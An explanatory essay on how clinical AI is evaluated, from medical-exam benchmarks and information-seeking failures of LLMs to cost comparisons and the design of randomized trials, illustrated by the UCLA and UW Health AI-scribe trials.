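Many models have been marketed using results from far easier tests than these. In *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argue that licensing exams are a poor way to judge clinical AI. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct option, whereas much clinical work involves finding the facts in a messy record. Passing also means something different for a new doctor, who has spent years under supervision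 on the wards as well. Raji and her coauthors want benchmarks built from real clinical tasks and data.

Exam scores are somewhat informative. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 LLMs and found a correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance. That is enough to rule out a weak model but not to choose between two strong ones. Performance also depends on the test's format. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI’s clinical communication skills* describes four models that did well on exam-style questions but worse when they had to get the same kind of information through conversation.

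In studies from 2026, many of the models' failures came early in a case, before the evidence was in. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports on an April study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Given full information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The apparent conflict with the 78.3% on CPCs is probably due partly to differences in marking. A CPC list succeeds if the one confirmed disease is anywhere on it, while a doctor's list should also include the other conditions worth ruling out.

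*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which they had to request each piece of data. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds of a case, but only 26% in the last round. Several requested one or two items and then committed to an answer without seeing the genetic results that determine treatment. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, it stayed that way to the end about two-thirds of the time.

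The models' written reasoning scored well throughout, with 91% of it reaching the threshold for high quality on an adapted version of the ten-point scale from the Healer cases. A model can therefore earn near-perfect marks for explanation, as o1-preview did, and still stop too soon. Braitsch and colleagues report no physician baseline, so it is unclear whether a specialist would do better or worse than 68%. The last round also required a more exact diagnosis than the first, which explains some of the apparent decline.

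Missing information is most dangerous when the patient doesn't know what to mention. A person with a bleed in the brain might say only that the headache began yesterday, and leave out that it reached its worst within seconds. Even the triage notes in Brodeur's study came from a nurse who knew what to ask. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Atman Labs, describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The models identified the information as insufficient for a decision in only 13.8% of cases when they had 20% of the history, compared with 5.2% when they had all of it.

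MAI-DxO's results suggest that developers can reduce poor information-seeking by designing a system around the search for facts. They don't show that the ordinary chatbots most people use have overcome this problem.

### Answers that depend on whose values count

More information would not settle every case. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues, with Manrai as senior author, illustrate this with growth hormone treatment. Hardly anyone would object to treating an eight-year-old who is very short, makes almost no growth hormone and has a mutation in the gene for it. The decision is harder for a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height. His hormone level peaks at 8 ng/L when doctors stimulate it, which is below the American cutoff of 10 but above the 7 that many other countries use. Daily injections for two years might add 2 cm to his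 height, or nothing.

Decision analysis, a method medicine took up in the 1950s, separates the probability of each outcome from its utility, a number for how much somebody values it. Suppose the boy and his doctor agree that he has a 40% chance of gaining the 2 cm. If he values the gain at 10 points and counts the injections as a loss of 3, treatment is the better choice (0.4 × 10 − 3 = +1). If his doctor values the gain at only 5 points, not treating is better (0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1). They agree on every medical fact, so a benchmark that marked one of them wrong would be scoring their preferences.

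An LLM will still give a default recommendation, which reflects its training data and the people who rated the model's answers. For one of GPT-4's predecessors, about 40 contractors did the rating. Yu and colleagues show that a user can also steer GPT-4 to consider the boy's case from the perspective of his doctor, his parents or his insurance company.

The same problem affects some of the scores in *Science*. For the five cases about what to do next, 25 physicians agreed on the marking scheme, so the model's 89% partly measures how closely its answers match their priorities. That standard is sensible when doctors and patients want the same thing, but when they don't, the researchers have to state whose preferences the marking scheme represents or collect patients' own.

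Kohane has since led a proposal in NEJM AI to label clinical AI tools with the values built into them, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Before buying a tool, a hospital could then learn that it is weighted toward a goal such as saving money or treating aggressively.

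## From test scores to trials in real care

A hospital could know a tool's scores, and even the values built into it, without knowing whether its patients would do better if doctors used the tool. Manrai thinks finding that out takes trials. Wolters Kluwer's *Navigating the future of evidence-based AI in healthcare* (2024) quotes him saying in a webinar that algorithms must be "not just innovative, but also rigorously tested for efficacy and safety."

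He made the case in more detail with the 2026 *Science* study, in which the model outscored earlier models and the physician baselines on almost every test. But scores on past cases can't show that care improves, so prospective trials should come next. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), a reprint of Harvard's announcement, he wanted the trials to establish whether, how and where hospitals should deploy such tools as aids to clinicians. In an NPR report, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, he denied that the results support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say."

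His claim about scores mostly holds. A review summarized by epocrates, a medical reference service, cites similar results, including 159 simulated consultations in which a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. An analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but 80 of the studies tested older versions of ChatGPT. The exceptions are tasks such as gathering information and adjusting a diagnosis by the right amount, which several models have done poorly.

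A high score doesn't guarantee better care, since clinicians may not act on a correct answer. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, describe a trial of a system that identified people with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of a stroke. Doctors who had the system did not start more patients on blood thinners. In another trial, showing oncologists an AI's predictions of which patients were likely to die led to more conversations about serious illness. No test on stored records could have shown this difference, because it depended on how the doctors responded.

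### Right diagnoses and unnecessary tests

Peter Brodeur, one of the *Science* study's first authors, warned in the Harvard announcement that a model could name the right disease but also suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. A study in NEJM AI in October 2026 measured how much extra care the models recommend. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits, asked each for a care plan, and priced the plans at Medicare rates. The general-purpose models' plans averaged $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 average for the treating physicians' plans (Vaidya, 2026, *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*). Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

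Tests made up about half of the difference, at $176 per visit for the models and $71 for the physicians. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and the models added some in 45% to 79% of those, often a standard blood panel. Telling the models to watch costs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Duff-Brown (2026) adds in *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* that systems built for medicine were no more restrained than ordinary chatbots.

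The study can't show how much of this was waste. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans added something that clinical guidelines supported and the physician had left out. The physicians had also met the patients, and they may have ordered tests without writing them down. In a different kind of test, a Microsoft diagnostic system with a budget of $8,000 per case spent $2,396, compared with $2,963 for physicians, according to Physicians Practice (2026). That test used 56 complex cases in which any doctor would order a lot of tests. Most of the excess in Aran's study came from ordinary visits that may have needed no tests, and benchmarks built from difficult cases include few such visits.

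In their commentary on the *Science* study, Hopkins and Cornelisse raised questions of safety and equity as well as cost. Han and colleagues found that only 22 of 86 trials reported patients' race or ethnicity, so it is hard to tell from the trials so far whether the tools work equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

### How to design a trial

In a 2024 editorial in NEJM AI, David Ouyang and Joseph Hogan, who later helped write the Fast Track editorial, called for more randomized trials. Han and colleagues searched for trials from January 2018 to November 2023 in which a modern AI system affected the care of real patients, and found 86. Of these, 37 were in gastroenterology, mostly tests of software that analyses the video during an endoscopy, and just four groups ran 24 of the 37. The main result was favourable in 81% of the 86 trials. That share is suspiciously high, and Han and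 colleagues think some unfavourable trials probably went unpublished.

Suppose a hospital wants to test an LLM that reads emergency records and suggests diagnoses. It must first decide whether to randomize patients, doctors or whole wards. If it randomizes patients, so that doctors see the suggestions for some but not others, the two groups will be closely matched. But a doctor who has just seen the model suggest a torn aorta may think of one in the next patient, who is in the control group. Randomizing doctors avoids much of this problem, and randomizing whole wards avoids more.

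Randomizing wards rather than individual patients requires a larger trial. Patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients would. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With 40 wards of 50 patients and a ρ of only 0.02, the divisor is 1.98, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,010 unrelated patients.

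Sometimes researchers can randomize something smaller than a patient, such as a single scan. Tradeoffs, a health policy news organization, describes a trial with 3,495 heart ultrasounds in which either an AI or a sonographer made the first reading and a cardiologist then checked it. The cardiologists spent nearly 20% less time on the scans the AI read. This kind of randomization works for a self-contained task but not for advice that may affect a patient's whole stay.

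The choice of comparison can reverse the result. An ambient AI scribe may save time for doctors who type their own notes but may slow down those who already have a human scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

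The size of a trial depends largely on the outcome it measures. Suppose 8% of patients die under usual care and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each group needs about 7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.01² patients, or roughly 10,900. The median trial in Han's review had 359 patients in total. The need for such large groups largely explains why just over half of the trials had a main outcome such as how many lesions the doctor detected, which matters less to patients but can be tested with far fewer of them.

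The hospital also has to decide when doctors see the output, and record whether they use it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on two Nigerian clinics where health workers wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments and could then revise the plan. Each patient therefore had an unassisted plan and an assisted one. Physicians who examined the same patients judged the plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, but the researchers needed the physicians' judgments and the laboratory tests to assess whether those changes were right.

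Randomization alone doesn't make a study a test of care. Mitchell (2025), in *Better Together*, reports a randomized trial in which doctors with access to a chatbot made safer decisions and took longer over them, but the trial used written cases instead of real patients. In his 2026 statements, Manrai asks for prospective trials but doesn't insist on randomization, which the 2023 letter he signed did require. The stricter requirement was right because, as Byrne (2024) argues, researchers who compare users of a tool with non-users can adjust only for recorded differences, and the important ones are often missing.

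### Two trials of AI scribes

NEJM AI published two randomized trials of ambient AI scribes in its December 2025 issue. They are almost certainly the two that went through Fast Track, since Corti's *AI Scribes are not yet productivity tools* describes them as the first such trials and at least one came out on the same day as the Fast Track editorial. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two products at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Majid Afshar and colleagues tested a third product at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) gives many of the details of that trial.

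| | UCLA | UW Health |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Microsoft DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| Participants | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| What chance decided | DAX, Nabla or no scribe | Whether access began in week 1, 7 or 13 |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Main outcome | Time spent writing each note | Burnout and professional fulfilment, each on a scale of 1 to 5 |
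| Main result | Nabla: 9.5% less time than the control group. DAX: 1.7% less, not significant | Burnout fell by 0.44 points. Fulfilment rose by 0.14, not significant |

At UCLA, physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time on a note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds. Without this control group, the software's effect would have looked nearly twice as large. The 23-second difference between the groups adds up to less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

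DAX users saved no measurable time, yet they reported about as much relief from burnout as Nabla users did. Perhaps a scribe makes a visit less tiring even when the paperwork takes as long. But everyone knew who had a scribe, and the participants had volunteered in response to emails and recommendations from their managers. People keen to try a tool may say they feel better once they get it.

The Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but starts at a randomly assigned time. This makes recruitment easier because nobody is permanently denied it. But by week 13 all 66 clinicians had the scribe, so the second half of the trial had no control group, which weakens the evidence that the benefits lasted.

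The fulfilment result, with a p-value of 0.04, did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Afshar's team had split the usual 0.05 threshold equally between their two main outcomes, which left a threshold of 0.025 for each.

Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) also reports that the scribe reduced work outside working hours by 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, that reduction shrank to about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The reduction in time spent on notes, about 20 minutes a day, held up in a similar check.

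An NEJM AI editorial about the trials was titled "AI Scribes Are Not Productivity Tools (Yet)", which fits these numbers. By January 2026, however, UW Health had extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians and reduced the number using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. The trial offers little support for replacing human scribes, since only 12 of its 66 participants had used a scribe before and it mostly compared the software with typing and dictation.

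### What scribes do to the medical record

In 2024 Liam McCoy, Manrai and Adam Rodman argued that text written by LLMs can degrade the medical record. The person most at risk from a bad note is often a later reader. A doctor who has just seen a patient may notice that an LLM's draft note leaves out a drug allergy, but a colleague who opens the record two years later has no way to detect the omission, and neither does an LLM that summarizes the record.

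The two trials only partly addressed this worry. In a survey, the UCLA physicians reported clinically significant errors "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. This was a general impression, and they couldn't report omissions they hadn't noticed. In Wisconsin, an LLM scored a sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. The lowest average, 3.97, was for drawing the information together, the part of a note that shows what the doctor thought. Afshar and Baumann give no comparable scores for notes that people wrote without the scribe. Professional coders found that notes matched the billed diagnoses better when clinicians used the scribe, but a note that supports the billing can still mislead the next doctor.

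Two smaller studies compared AI notes with human ones and got different results. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration and summarized in NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of each of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know which notes were AI-written generally scored the human notes higher. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 compared with 34.6 for the human notes, but slightly lower for accuracy.

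Working conditions may explain the difference. The clinicians in the Veterans study did not write under the pressures of a real clinic, a limitation the study acknowledges in a passage quoted by Awesome Capital (2026). Doctors probably write better notes than the software when they have time, but they may leave out more when the waiting room is full.

None of these studies examined how the notes affected the people who later read them. A trial could do so by giving doctors records written with or without a scribe and counting the mistakes they make about the patient. It would take years to find out whether errors accumulate as one note draws on another.

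### Whether trials are too slow

The main objection to Manrai's programme is that trials take too long. By the time the *Science* study appeared, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, a study of more than 20,000 visit notes, suggests that AI scribes have spread so fast that randomized trials may no longer be feasible.

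A paper calls clinical AI a "two-way moving target" because both the models and medical practice change during a study. It proposes a short randomized deployment with a control group. Changes in practice that affect everyone also affect the control group, so the comparison stays fair. The UCLA trial, which collected its data in two months, shows that this can work. The 18-second change in its control group is an example of what it had to allow for. Publication then took almost 11 months, so journals cause much of the delay, and Fast Track tries to shorten their part of it.

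Vanderbilt University Medical Center recommends adaptive platform trials, in which researchers can drop failing versions of a tool and add new ones without setting up a new trial each time. Afshar's team monitors for changes after a trial. The vendor can alter the scribe without telling the hospital, so the team checks every two weeks whether the scribe's effect on documentation has changed. The team found no such change during the trial, according to Consultant360.

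Short trials can still miss rare harms. The UCLA physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits and reported one mild adverse event and no serious ones. The true rate of serious events could still be as high as about one in 5,000, because an event that doesn't occur in n visits can have a rate of up to about 3/n. UW Health's clinicians had created 208,447 notes with their scribe by early 2026. If one in 5,000 of those visits involved serious harm, the total would be about 40. A two-month trial also can't show whether doctors lose skills they stop practising, or whether a missed cancer comes to light the following year.

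Researchers can instead compare clinicians who already use a tool with those who don't. A study in JAMA compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions, according to RheumNow. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports a saving of about 16 minutes of documentation per shift. The study is far larger than either trial, and its estimate is close to Wisconsin's, but early adopters may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

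### Doctors who are not waiting

Meanwhile, most American clinicians have started using AI without a trial. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study in JAMA of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. The service had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, the physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the study sent it 270 million queries. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author, said there is still little information on how such use affects patients.

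Of these clinicians' queries, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Only 13.9% were about diagnosis, which researchers have tested most. Many queries were outside the clinician's own specialty, where they are less likely to recognize bad advice.

Such widespread use also makes future trials harder. Doctors in a control group can consult OpenEvidence or a chatbot on their phones, and the more who do, the smaller the measured difference between the groups will be, even if AI is helping both. Researchers can record that use or compare AI tools with each other, as the UCLA trial did with DAX and Nabla. Such a comparison would help a hospital choose between products, but it wouldn't show whether patients are better off than they would be without any of them.
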